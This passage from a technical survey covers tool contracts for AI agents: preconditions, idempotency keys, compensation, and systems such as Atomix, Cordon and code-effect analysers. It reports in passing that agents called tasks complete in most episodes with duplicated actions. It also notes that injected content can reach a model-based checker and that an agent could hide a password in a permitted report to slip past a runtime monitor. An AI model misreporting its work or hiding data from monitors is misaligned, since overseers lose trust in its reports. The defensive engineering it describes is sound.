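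An audit log lets the shop reconstruct what happened to its money, though it prevents nothing by itself. A trace of the agent's run is mainly for debugging. Nakrani's log entry includes the refund's identifier, which exists only once the refund has succeeded. If the shop writes only that entry, a call whose reply gets lost may leave no record, so the shop should write one entry before the call and another after it. The host's or server's code has to write both, to a store that the agent can't edit.

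With these corrections, the contract looks like this:

```yaml
tool: issue_refund
permission:
  credential: refunds_only_key
  customer: ticket.customer_id
arguments:
  payment_id: belongs to ticket.customer_id
  amount_cents: above 0, at most the unrefunded remainder
effects: [shop balance, customer card, stock count, customer email]
class: IRREVERSIBLE-WRITE
idempotency:
  key: ticket.refund_request_id   # the host creates it
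  same_key_new_arguments: reject
rollback: none
limits: { per_request: 1, per_customer_per_day: 5 }
audit: [before_call, after_call]
approval: if amount_cents > 5000
```

The `effects` line lets a reviewer see why the tool has its class, though it is not one of the seven properties. The contract also needs rules for the tool's output. Nakrani describes a tool that returned an empty value for a disputed amount. The software turned it into the word "null", which the model treated as data. The remedy is to declare which fields may be empty and to show the model an explicit marker when a value is missing.

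### Preconditions, postconditions and effect sets

A gate can't evaluate a phrase like "at most the unrefunded remainder", so the contract needs a formal version. The usual form is the Hoare triple, which places a program between a precondition and a postcondition of the kind Meyer described. For a refund of amount `a` on payment `p` under request `k`, it could look like this:

```text
before:      owner(p) = ticket customer
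             0 < a <= charged(p) - refunded(p)
             no refund exists for request k
call:        issue_refund(p, a, k)
after:       refunded(p) has grown by exactly a
             exactly one refund exists for request k
may change:  refund records, shop balance, customer card,
             stock count, customer inbox
```

The third precondition serves the same purpose as the idempotency key, which is to prevent duplicate refunds. Without this precondition, repeating the 30-dollar refund on the 80-dollar order would be valid, because 50 dollars remain.

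The last part is the declared effect set, which lists everything the tool may change. A postcondition lists only what must be true afterwards, so a tool that refunds the 30 dollars and also uploads the customer list to an analytics company still satisfies both the precondition and the postcondition. The upload isn't in the effect set, so the contract forbids it. The effect set is also the hardest part to enforce, because nobody can monitor everything a tool might change. The shop can partly enforce it with a network rule that lets the tool's server reach only the systems named in the set.

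A precondition can do more than a postcondition for an action like this, because it stops the money from leaving. Whoever runs the gate can also add preconditions without changing the tool. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) wraps a tool so that an agent can call it only when the tool's original conditions and a new one all hold. One example is a settlement tool that can run only after the contract's goal has been met. It takes no arguments from the caller, so an agent can't supply the wrong amount.

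Some conditions are hard to handle this way, such as whether a photo really shows a cracked lamp. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the contract consult an "expert" tool for these, which may be a language model. This is practical, but an expert that reads a customer's photo or email is again vulnerable to prompt injection.

When a precondition fails, the gate can return the conditions that were false. *StateMirror* (2026), a paper on coding agents, likewise defines a hallucinated tool call as one that makes at least one assumption that is false in the current state. A message such as "Payment not found" gives the model something to correct, whereas a refusal without a reason may lead it to guess again.

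### How ToolGate uses a Hoare triple

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a complete system around such triples. It keeps a store of facts that it treats as verified, and it lets a tool's result into the store only if the result passes the tool's postcondition. Their example is a tool that lists the files in a folder. The store holds the name of the current folder and a record of the file system, and a call goes like this:

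1. The precondition requires that there is a current folder and that the record contains it. If not, the tool doesn't run.
2. The tool runs and returns a list of files.
3. The postcondition requires that this list equals the one in the record for that folder.
4. If the lists match, ToolGate saves the result as the latest listing. If they differ, it discards the result and leaves the store as it was.

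The third step works only if the system already has the answer. If another program has just added a file, ToolGate discards the tool's list even though it is correct. The example is simplified, and the postconditions in the paper's longer examples mostly check form, such as whether a weather report contains a temperature and a humidity.

For tools with side effects, the timing is a bigger problem. The postcondition runs after the tool has acted, so it can protect the agent's picture of the world but can't prevent the side effects. In one of the examples, a weather service leaves out the humidity, and ToolGate discards the answer and tries a second service. That is sensible for a weather lookup, but if a refund tool's reply lacked one field, the system could discard the reply even though the payment had gone through, then look for another tool to make the payment again.

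Liu and colleagues measured task success but not harm. On three groups of 33 to 45 tasks each (navigation, code repositories and financial analysis), an agent with GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% with neither. Postconditions therefore helped more with finishing tasks, but every call they rejected had already run. Preconditions rejected 17.6% of all calls and postconditions rejected 11.8%. About half of the postcondition rejections were for empty results.

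The account of preconditions is not quite consistent. The largest group of rejections involves invented values, such as file identifiers that don't exist. But the formal definition makes a precondition depend only on the stored facts, and the published algorithm checks the precondition before it fills in the arguments. A refund contract has to check the arguments too, because refunds of $30 and $3,000 can start from identical facts.

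### What each format leaves out

Planning software uses a third format. Iyer and Babu list six items for each tool: a description, the facts it requires, the facts it produces, a cost, a risk level and a set of authorization facts. `issue_refund` might require `payment_found`, produce `refund_issued`, carry high risk and need the authorization fact `refund_approved`. Their system shows the model a medium- or high-risk tool only when all its required and authorization facts are present and the tool lies on a path to the goal. Only trusted steps, such as user confirmation, may create authorization facts, so a customer's email can't create `refund_approved`.

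| Field | Tool Trust Contract | ToolGate | Planner tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope of access | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on argument values | Yes | Not in the formal definition | No |
| Preconditions on the state | Only through the arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Effects | One class for the whole tool | Updates to the stored facts | Facts produced |
| Check on the result | Advised, outside the seven | Yes | No |
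| Risk level | Three classes | No | Three levels |
| Evidence of approval | Approval rule, outside the seven | No | Yes |
| Idempotency, rollback | Yes | No | No |
| Rate limits, audit log | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of a call | No | No | Yes |

The word "effect" is misleading here because, for a planner, it means a fact that later steps can use. `refund_issued` is an effect, but the confirmation email isn't unless someone adds a fact for it. None of the three formats requires a full list of what a call changes in the world.

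The planner's model also never removes facts. Each call only adds what the tool produced to the existing state, so `refund_approved` stays true after the first refund, and a single approval allows a second. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their scheme does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorization or bad arguments to an authorized tool. A shop that uses a planner still needs the limits and argument checks from the practitioner's list.

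### One broad tool or several narrow ones

The narrower a tool is, the more precise its contract can be. The file manager that could either read or delete needed hints that described deletion, its worst action. A full contract for that tool would also have to set its class, permission and approval rule to fit deletion.

Advice on making agents effective instead favors fewer tools, since models tend to choose less well from a long list. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends a few well-chosen tools that don't overlap. It suggests replacing three lookups with one `get_customer_context`, and separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with one `schedule_event`. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team keeps its coding agent to about 20 tools.

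These two mergers affect a contract very differently. The first combines three reads into a larger read, so the class stays the same, but every call now returns all of the customer's data, including notes that may contain an injection. The second combines reads with a write, so an agent that only has to check whether a colleague is free on Tuesday needs permission to create events.

Models may perform worse with many tools mostly because they see them all at once. Babu and Iyer ran four models on 102 office tasks with simulated tools. With all 100 tools visible, the models completed 77.5% of the tasks and used about 26,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task. With a filter that used inferred contracts to show one tool at a time, they completed 98.0% and used about 2,500. But the filter needs good contracts. When the strongest model inferred them from documentation alone, the filter showed the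 right next tool at only 84.1% of steps. Using records of earlier calls as well fixed this, at least in the simulation.

Narrow tools help only if the model picks them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that displaying each tool's privilege cut premature choices of over-privileged tools by half to two thirds on larger models. Some of these choices remained, which is a good reason not to register the broad tool if the narrow ones cover the job.

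A reasonable rule is to merge tools whose contracts would be nearly the same and to split a tool where the class, the permission or the approval rule changes. The shop could merge its order lookups and split its refunds in two. `refund_duplicate_charge` can run without approval, because the server can verify that the customer paid twice. `refund_goodwill` requires judgment, so a person approves it. With this split, the shop has to write a second contract and do a second review whenever the payment system changes. The two tools also have to share one daily count per customer, since separate counts of five would allow ten refunds a day.

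## Declaring what is needed to retry or undo a call

Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier's 400-dollar invoice through a tool named `pay_invoice`, and the call times out. The money may have moved, or the request may have got lost on the way. The host can finish the job in three ways, and each is a bet:

- It can call the tool again. If the first payment went through, the supplier now has 800 dollars.
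- It can assume success and mark the invoice as paid. If the request got lost, the supplier has nothing.
- It can ask for a refund and start over. If the first payment never happened, the supplier may send back money that the shop never paid.

If the agent waits, it avoids guessing whether the call took effect, but the invoice stays open. A better model couldn't tell either, because a timeout looks the same whether or not the call took effect, so the tool has to provide the missing information. According to Trofimov and Novikov, a tool can offer an idempotency key, a status query or a durable acknowledgment (a receipt that survives a crash).

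### Settling an unknown outcome

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested how models choose after a timeout. In their setup a lookup finds no trace of the action, which could mean three different things. Applied to the invoice, their scoring gives this number of payments in the end:

| What the host does | The first call failed for good | The first call is still running | The first call worked, but the lookup lags |
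|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits or gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original key is the only choice that works in every column, as long as the server still has it stored. But the host can't always learn from the retry what happened. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the first response to a key and returns it on every retry, even if that response was a server error. After such an error, the shop can retry safely, but the response won't show whether the money moved. The shop has to look up the payment or wait for a notification. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. In version 2, Stripe instead tries to complete the unfinished work on a retry. A contract should therefore state how long a key lasts and what a repeated call returns.

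Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that a status query isn't enough to make a retry safe when the first request may still be on its way. Suppose a payment request has either been lost or is stuck in a queue and will run in ten minutes. Until then, every query shows no payment in either case, so the host can't tell which has happened. To finish the job if the request was lost, the host must pay again at some point, say after five minutes. It will do the same if the request is queued, and the queued payment will then go through as well.

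The host can decide whether to retry if it has a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, because it can wait that long and then check the payment's status. It can also decide if the status query distinguishes a payment that has not happened yet from one that never will. A tool author who offers a status query should declare one of these two facts, along with any delay before new payments appear in the query's results.

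Li also ran 25,930 simulated tasks, mostly with current models, and injected failures into the models' posts, charges and emails. Li told the models to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Offering an idempotency key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

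Waiting was a poor substitute for keys unless the delay was short and known. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a one-hour maximum got 84% of tasks exactly right and took an average of 50 minutes per task. Having the software around the model attach keys got 94% right in a minute and a half.

Most models use keys when they can, but not reliably. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a delayed request caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or invented a new one for the retry. In *RetryBench*, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid key as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key". Two larger models made no mistakes with either wording. These results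 support the refund contract's rule that the host creates the key. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this to tool authors. Its `idempotentHint` annotation does not supply an idempotency key. Under the July 2026 revision, if a response stream over HTTP breaks, the request in progress is lost and the client must send it again with a new request ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise the repeat. An official extension for long-running tasks gives the host a handle for checking progress, but the handle can also get lost, and then the host still can't determine whether the call took effect. For now, the practical place for a key is in the tool's own arguments.

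### Effect histories

Trofimov and Novikov describe these failures with effect histories, which record what happened in the world separately from what the host observed. The double payment looks like this:

| Step | In the world | What the host knows |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 400 dollars move | Outcome unknown |
| Second attempt | Another 400 dollars move | Payment confirmed |
| End of the task | The supplier has 800 dollars | One invoice paid |

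Both attempts belong to one logical operation, paying this invoice. An effect survives if it happened and nothing later neutralized it. A task ends when the host either commits it, which means counting it as done, or aborts it. The history is safe if the surviving effects fit that ending. Here the host committed a task that called for one payment, but two payments survive, so the history is not safe.

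The outcome of a database transaction can also be unknown, but only temporarily, because the participants run a recovery protocol that determines it. A third-party tool usually runs no such protocol, so a call's outcome can stay "unknown" permanently.

Under this definition, a host breaks the rules if it requests a refund without evidence that the payment happened, even if the payment did happen. The same request is allowed if the refund tool itself checks for the payment and does nothing when there isn't one.

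### Eight ways for the effects to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue lists eight anomalies in three groups. The last column shows what the tool or the system around it must provide before a host can rule out each anomaly.

| Group | Anomaly | What goes wrong | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | A way to recognise repeats |
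| | Missing committed effect | The task counts as done, but a required action never happened | An authoritative outcome, and a way to commit several actions together |
| | Orphaned compensation | The host undoes a call that may never have taken effect | Settling the outcome before undoing |
| Workflow | Uncompensated residue | The host aborts the task, but an effect remains | Staging, or a compensation that works |
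| | Premature externalization | An action takes effect before the host knows whether the task will go ahead | A quote, a dry run or a hold |
| | Contaminated speculation | A surviving action relies on one that the host undid | Tracking of dependencies, and control over when actions commit |
| Interaction | Conflicting externalization | Independent agents change the same thing, and the order matters | Coordination at the shared resource |
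| | Phantom compensation | The host undoes an action after an outsider has reacted to it | Control over who sees the action, and when |

The unpaid, doubly paid and wrongly refunded invoices are the three uncertainty anomalies. The workflow anomalies can occur even when the host knows the outcome of every call. Suppose an agent explores two plans for a meeting at once and reserves a room under one of them. The other plan is chosen, and the agent sends invitations that name that room. The host then cancels the reservation along with the rejected plan. Every call succeeded, but the guests have been invited to a room that is no longer reserved.

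The interaction anomalies involve another party. Two coding agents might start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible updates, or a supplier might act on an offer that the shop's agent later withdraws.

These capabilities make protection possible, but the host still has to use them. The catalogue also omits many ordinary problems, such as an agent that makes a booking in the wrong city or a tool whose author falsely declares it reversible.

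### A trip for 1,500 euros

Residue is easiest to see in Trofimov and Novikov's main example. An agent has 1,500 euros for a trip, and to save time it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros, so the host aborts the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has lost 900 euros and has no trip, even though both tools worked correctly.

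The host needed a way to check both prices without buying anything. If the flight had been declared irreversible, the host could have booked the hotel first and the flight last, but it would still have seen the flight's price only when it paid.

Quotes would be enough for the host to read 900 and 700, add them up and stop. But prices can change between the quote and the booking, and a hold avoids that problem. The airline might keep a seat at 900 euros for half an hour while the host gets a price from the hotel. If the total is too high, the host lets the hold lapse. The contract has to state when a hold expires, how to release it and who can see it in the meantime.

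Some actions allow neither. An agent that haggles over a price can't learn the seller's answer without making an offer, so the best it can do is make offers it can take back.

### Four limits on what a host can guarantee

Trofimov and Novikov also give four limits that apply to any host whose tools are black boxes. They argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work, although Li's proof covers an important case of the first limit.

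1. **Without an authoritative outcome, a host can't both finish the task and guarantee a safe result.** After an ambiguous call, retrying risks a duplicate, committing risks a missing effect, and compensating risks undoing something that never happened. Aborting without compensation risks leaving an effect behind. Waiting carries none of these risks, but it doesn't finish the task.
2. **A host has no general way to repair a conflict between irreversible actions whose order matters.** To repair it, the host would have to undo at least one action and apply them again in a sensible order, and irreversibility rules that out. Something has to put the calls in order beforehand, such as a queue in front of the shared resource.
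3. **Compensation does not reach outsiders.** If a supplier turns down another customer because of an order that the agent later cancels, cancelling the order doesn't bring that customer back. The host can only control when the supplier sees the order.
4. **A host can't make irreversible actions on different tools happen all together or not at all.** It has to release them one at a time. If it crashes after the first, it can't undo that one and may be unable to complete the next. To avoid this, the tools themselves must support a two-step protocol, in which each one first prepares to act and then acts on a final signal.

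Because of these limits, a contract author can make some promises only if whoever runs the tool cooperates. For example, a shop can't find out what a payment service doesn't report, however carefully it writes the code that wraps the service.

### Why "reversible" is too coarse

Sorting tools into reversible and irreversible ones hides differences that matter for recovery. Trofimov and Novikov use five properties: idempotence, invertibility, timing, determinism and commutativity. (Two actions commute if their order makes no difference.) Any of these can hold without the others, as some everyday actions show:

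| Action | Safe to repeat? | Can someone undo it? | Does it commute with another call of its kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 lamps to the stock count | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set the stock count to 40 | Yes | Only with a record of the old count | No, if the other call sets a different number |
| Send an email | No | No | Usually |

Actions that can't be undone differ in whether a host can delay them. Nobody can unsend an email, but a host can hold it back until the rest of the task has succeeded. A host can't hold back an offer in a negotiation, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

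Determinism matters when a tool contains a language model. If the tool writes and sends a reply to a customer, a second call may send a different reply. The two replies may contradict each other, and a filter for identical messages won't catch the second.

Commutativity is a property of a pair of actions, and it can depend on the state of the world. Two payments of 300 dollars can run in either order if the account holds 1,000 dollars, but if it holds 500, whichever payment runs second fails. No single tool's contract can state this, so whoever runs the shared account has to declare it for that account.

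### Declaring how to compensate a call

Undoing one action with another is an old idea from databases. A long transaction can hold resources and delay many shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, so that other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

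Compensation often only approximates undoing. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers compensation ranging from plain undo to actions specific to one application. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that the data may not return to its original state, and recommends making each compensating step idempotent because the compensation can also fail partway through.

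With agents, someone also has to work out the arguments of the compensating call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this to a language model, which may hallucinate them at the moment when something has already gone wrong. The tool's author can fix the arguments in advance instead. A declaration for the hotel tool might look like this (the format is only an illustration, since no standard one exists):

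```yaml
tool: book_hotel
retry:
  key: booking_request_id        # the host creates it
  key_lasts: 24h
  repeat_returns: original_result
status:
  call: get_booking(booking_request_id)
  answers: [booked, pending, will_never_run]
before_booking:
  quote: quote_room
  hold: { call: hold_room, expires: 30m }
compensation:
  call: cancel_booking(booking_request_id)
  if_no_booking: do_nothing
  deadline: 48h before arrival
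  restores: full price
```

The cancellation uses the host's own request ID because the host may not have a booking number. The hotel sends that number in its reply, and the host most needs to cancel when the reply is lost. The `if_no_booking` line makes it safe to cancel when the host doesn't know whether the booking succeeded, as long as no earlier booking request is still on its way.

### Atomix

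Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that acts on declarations like these. Each tool gets a small adapter, about 17 lines long on average. The adapter names the resources a call touches, an idempotency key, a class of effect and, where possible, a compensation. The class determines when the tool runs:

- **Reversible**, such as a refundable booking: the tool runs immediately. If the task fails, Atomix runs the compensations in reverse order.
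- **Bufferable**, such as a change to a local file: Atomix stores the change and applies it when the task commits.
- **Irreversible**, such as an email: Atomix holds the call, tells the agent that it is queued, and makes the call only when the task commits.

Before a task commits, the software that runs the agents must declare that no more calls will follow. Atomix then waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish, and aborts the task if anything the agent read has changed since. This stops one agent from changing the address on an order that another agent has just cancelled.

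For the trip, the adapter should class the non-refundable flight as irreversible. Atomix would then book the hotel but hold back the flight booking, and it would cancel the hotel if the host aborted the task. Atomix does not check budgets itself, however. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions, and it stopped all 22 once Mohammadi and colleagues added a validation rule. Someone has to write the 1,500-euro limit as such a rule, and the rule needs a quoted price for the flight.

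The main test used simulated retail support tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model. When each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without duplicates or leftovers. Six alternatives, including sagas, managed between 0% and 7%. A simpler method that restores the workflow from a checkpoint and replays it reached 53%, which is statistically a tie. (The alternatives were reimplementations of each mechanism, not complete products.)

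Atomix did better than checkpoints on irreversible actions. In 500 trials, something went wrong and the workflow should have ended without sending its email. Atomix sent none of these emails, replay sent 200, and sagas sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed roughly 30 to 50 lines of code per tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out in the other trials.

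All of this depends on truthful adapters. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. They also tried different mistakes in 200 trials each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No harm, though calls may wait for each other needlessly |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
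| Gives the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects got through |
| Leaves out the compensation | 35 irreversible effects remained, with an alert |

Authors should therefore list more when they aren't sure what a call touches, and declare the call irreversible when they aren't sure whether anyone can undo it.

The limits on black-box tools also apply to Atomix. If a task has two irreversible calls, Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it can only record which one went through. Outsiders can also see reversible calls before the task commits, so a hotel may turn away another guest because of a booking that Atomix later cancels.

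### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more effects than Atomix does. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace that only the agent can read, and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all the pending changes together, including which earlier results each one came from. If the check passes, Cordon moves the files into the real workspace and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

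The outbox also needs idempotency keys. If Cordon crashes after dispatching a message, it won't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first dispatch didn't complete. Without that evidence, it records the case for audit or compensation. This risks losing a message to avoid sending it twice, which seems right for payments but less so for a fire alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent causes harm over several steps, such as leaking a secret from a log file in a summary. An agent without protection caused harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and methods stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around risks that a check on a single call tends to miss, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would help in ordinary use.

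Undoing local changes also worked well. Over 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon rolled back the bad step in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and work could always continue. Resetting the files with Git, the usual version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences because Git restores only the files it tracks. Adding a cleanup command fixed most of this, but it failed in the scenario where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Tasks took longer with Cordon. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

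Like Atomix, Cordon relies on a specification of what each tool reads, writes and sends. It either rejects a call whose effects it can't identify or logs the call as a violation. For shell commands, Cordon gets better evidence than a declaration by running the command on a copy of the workspace, with the network blocked by default, and checking which files changed. In one test, a routine-looking helper command tried to write to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote logins, and Cordon found the change before it reached the real file. Cordon has no copy of a remote booking or payment service to inspect, so it has to rely on the specification for those calls.

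## Checking that a declaration matches what the tool does

Atomix and Cordon work only as well as the descriptions of the tools they manage. MCP provides no way to check a description against the tool's code, so anyone who relies on a declaration has to arrange that check.

The options for checking a declaration are to analyse the tool's code, run the tool in a sandbox, infer a contract from documentation and past calls, or have a person review the declaration. Code analysis requires the source, and sandboxing requires the tool's server to start, which many servers fail to do.

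### How often declarations are wrong

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of tools from 2,214 Python servers with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. Among the other 17,030, they found 1,907 (11.2%) whose code did not match the description. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

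Most of the mismatches were not hidden side effects. The most common problem, at 35% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or roughly 470 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools with a description. That is probably an undercount, because the researchers filed each tool under its main problem and some tools had several. Their examples include:

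- a trading tool that promises to ask the user before each order, and then submits the order without asking
- a PDF converter that claims to work locally but uploads the file to an outside service
- a tool for saving generated code that also changes the file's permissions to make it executable
- an "echo" tool that adds a secret key from the server's environment to each reply

The trading tool is especially bad, because a host could reasonably skip its own confirmation dialog if the tool promises to show one.

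For each tool, a program collected the main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answered two questions: whether the tool's description and code were consistent, and whether they were inconsistent. If its answers contradicted each other, the model made the final decision in response to a third prompt.

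The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 hand-labelled tools, asking a model only whether the declaration matched what the tool did found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only whether the two conflicted found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. Combining the two questions found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96% of the alarms were correct. Anyone who uses a model to check a contract should probably ask both questions.

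The 97.5% figure overstates the checker's detection rate. Half of the 400 sampled tools were ones the checker had flagged, whereas in the full set it cleared about eight tools for each one it flagged. It had wrongly cleared 5 of the 200 other tools in the sample. If the same share holds for everything it cleared, it missed about 380 mismatches, its detection rate was nearer 83%, and the true share of mismatched tools is about 13%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

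Mismatches also cluster by server. The 183 servers with three or more mismatched tools account for 60% of the cases, so someone who finds one wrong description on a server should check that server's other descriptions. An ordinary security scan is a poor substitute for comparing descriptions with what the tools do. Shi and colleagues constructed 280 mismatches. Their own checker flagged 263 of them, the agent scanner Agent Scan flagged 69, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged 12.

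The study covers descriptions written for models, not the four MCP hints. A tool can have a vague description and correct hints, or the reverse, so the 11.2% figure doesn't measure how often `readOnlyHint` is wrong.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the simulated tools that researchers use to test agents. They turned each tool's documentation into a contract that a program can evaluate. Their checker records the state of the simulated world, calls the tool, records the state again and compares the change with the contract. For each precondition, the checker tries to make one call that meets it and one that breaks it.

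One of these tools adds mobile data to a phone line, and its documentation requires the line to be active. The checker found a suspended line and requested 40 gigabytes for it. The tool added the data and created an $80 bill because someone had commented out the code that enforced the rule.

In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change anything behave differently from their documentation. The audit supports a defect rate only for AgentDojo, because the researchers chose the other benchmarks and tools partly for defects they already knew about. They also knew of or suspected four of the five AgentDojo defects before running the checker. The fifth is in the tool that cancels calendar events, which leaves a cancelled event in the calendar although its documentation states that the event will no longer appear there.

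Simulated tools simplify things on purpose, and in their audit Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as a defect only if the tool's interface doesn't disclose it to the agent. A comment in the source code isn't enough, because the agent never sees it. A tool in MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, fails this test because it reports that a change to a patient's record "executed successfully" although no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper explains the shortcut, but the agent isn't told. A tool's author can repair a mismatch by changing either the code or the text the agent sees, and for a harmless side effect the text is usually easier to change.

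### What no static check can decide

A static check examines code without running it. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) show in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that no procedure, static checks included, can decide for every tool, before the tool is admitted for use, whether a forbidden effect such as deleting a file is absent. Their proof relies on the undecidability of another problem and on assumptions that they state explicitly.

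The halting problem shows how such an argument works. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Now take any program P that has no side effects of its own, and build this tool around it:

```text
tidy_up(file):
    run P
    delete file
```

The tool deletes the file if P finishes, and otherwise it never gets that far. A checker that was right about every tool of this form would also be right about whether every P finishes, and Turing showed that no program can be. (This version assumes that a tool may contain arbitrary code, which is true of tools written in any common programming language.)

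The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every tool, but a checker can still be right about most of them. It can also be designed so that its only errors are false alarms. A conservative analyser finds the deletion in `tidy_up` and reports that the tool may delete files, without trying to work out whether P finishes. If P never finishes, the report is a false alarm, and the shop may give up a harmless tool. But the analyser won't clear a tool that deletes files, provided it recognises every way of deleting one.

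A runtime check is easier because it doesn't require prediction. When the agent or tool attempts an action, the check compares that action with the contract and with what has happened so far. David and colleagues prove that it is decidable whether the action violates the contract. Any violation also shows up after a finite number of steps, so a monitor can block the step that would complete it.

Their example is an agent that tests the security of a client's website. Its contract allows up to 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only of types meant for reading. One page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which looks similar but belongs to a different domain. Nobody could have predicted this by analyzing the agent's code, because whoever runs the website chooses the redirect. To catch the violation, the monitor only has to check the next request's address against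 the contract.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model, but only if every effect reaches the monitor before it happens. A tool with a network connection that bypasses the monitor voids the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of permitted messages, so an agent could hide a password in a report it is allowed to send.

### Deriving the effects from the code

Adam and colleagues at Brown University combined a conservative analyser with runtime checks. Their main example is `write_file(path, content)`, which also sends the length of the content to a metrics service without disclosing that it does so.

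The analyser starts at the tool's entry point and follows every function that the tool can reach. It looks for standard library calls that touch files or the network, and traces which inputs can influence them. The result is a short summary of effects, which Adam and colleagues call a synopsis. For this tool it amounts to:

```text
path     ->  file write
content  ->  file write
content  ->  network write
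```

The last line exposes the metrics. The server sends the synopsis to the host when it connects, and before each call the host checks the synopsis against a policy for the current situation. The example policy allows network writes in general but forbids them when the session involves sensitive data. The host would therefore allow the tool for an open-source project but refuse it for a closed codebase.

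For some tools, the synopsis is enough to check the declaration. Another tool on the same server, for example, only draws up a plan and has no external effects, so the host can allow it under any policy.

File access is harder because the path arrives with each call, so the analyser has to allow for any path. The user may want the agent to write inside the project folder but not to the configuration file that runs whenever a terminal opens. A host that relied on the synopsis alone could not distinguish the two, and would have to refuse every write.

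The remedy is to put a small sandbox around each effect. The developer replaces the ordinary file write with a version that also takes a set of limits, which the host supplies for that call. If the path lies outside the limits, the write fails. One server can then handle simultaneous requests from users with different limits, which isn't possible with a single sandbox around the whole server.

Because the developer could forget a sandbox or ignore the host's limits, the analyser makes a second pass. It checks that no unprotected effects remain and that no code could modify the limits before they reach the sandbox. The host rejects calls to tools with unprotected effects unless the policy explicitly allows those effects.

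Adam and colleagues tried this on one server written in Rust, using three scenarios. In the first, the agent saves a key to a settings file and edits the terminal's configuration. In the second, it edits code with the metrics-sending tool, and in the third it publishes a project on GitHub. Each scenario had a version the user would want and a harmful one, such as publishing a project that contains a secret key.

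| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Wanted versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis and per-call sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are too few to establish an error rate. The researchers also assumed a source of correct policies, so the test doesn't cover the hard problem of working out what the user would permit. The test does show why code analysis benefits from a runtime check, because the analysis alone was safe but blocked legitimate work.

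A synopsis describes the code that the analyser read, but the server may be running different code. The full design therefore requires remote attestation, in which special hardware in the server's machine certifies which program is running. The prototype has only the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified host. This is enough to guard against careless developers, which is its purpose, but without attestation a user can't verify that a synopsis from a stranger's server matches the code running there.

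The analysis also covers only the tool's own code. For `issue_refund`, it would find a network write to the payment company, but it couldn't distinguish a refund from a harmless lookup at the same address or discover that the payment company then emails the customer. Adam and colleagues list shell commands, databases and web services as areas the analyser can't cover. They also expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, which many tool authors use and which are harder to analyse than Rust.

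### Running the tool and watching it

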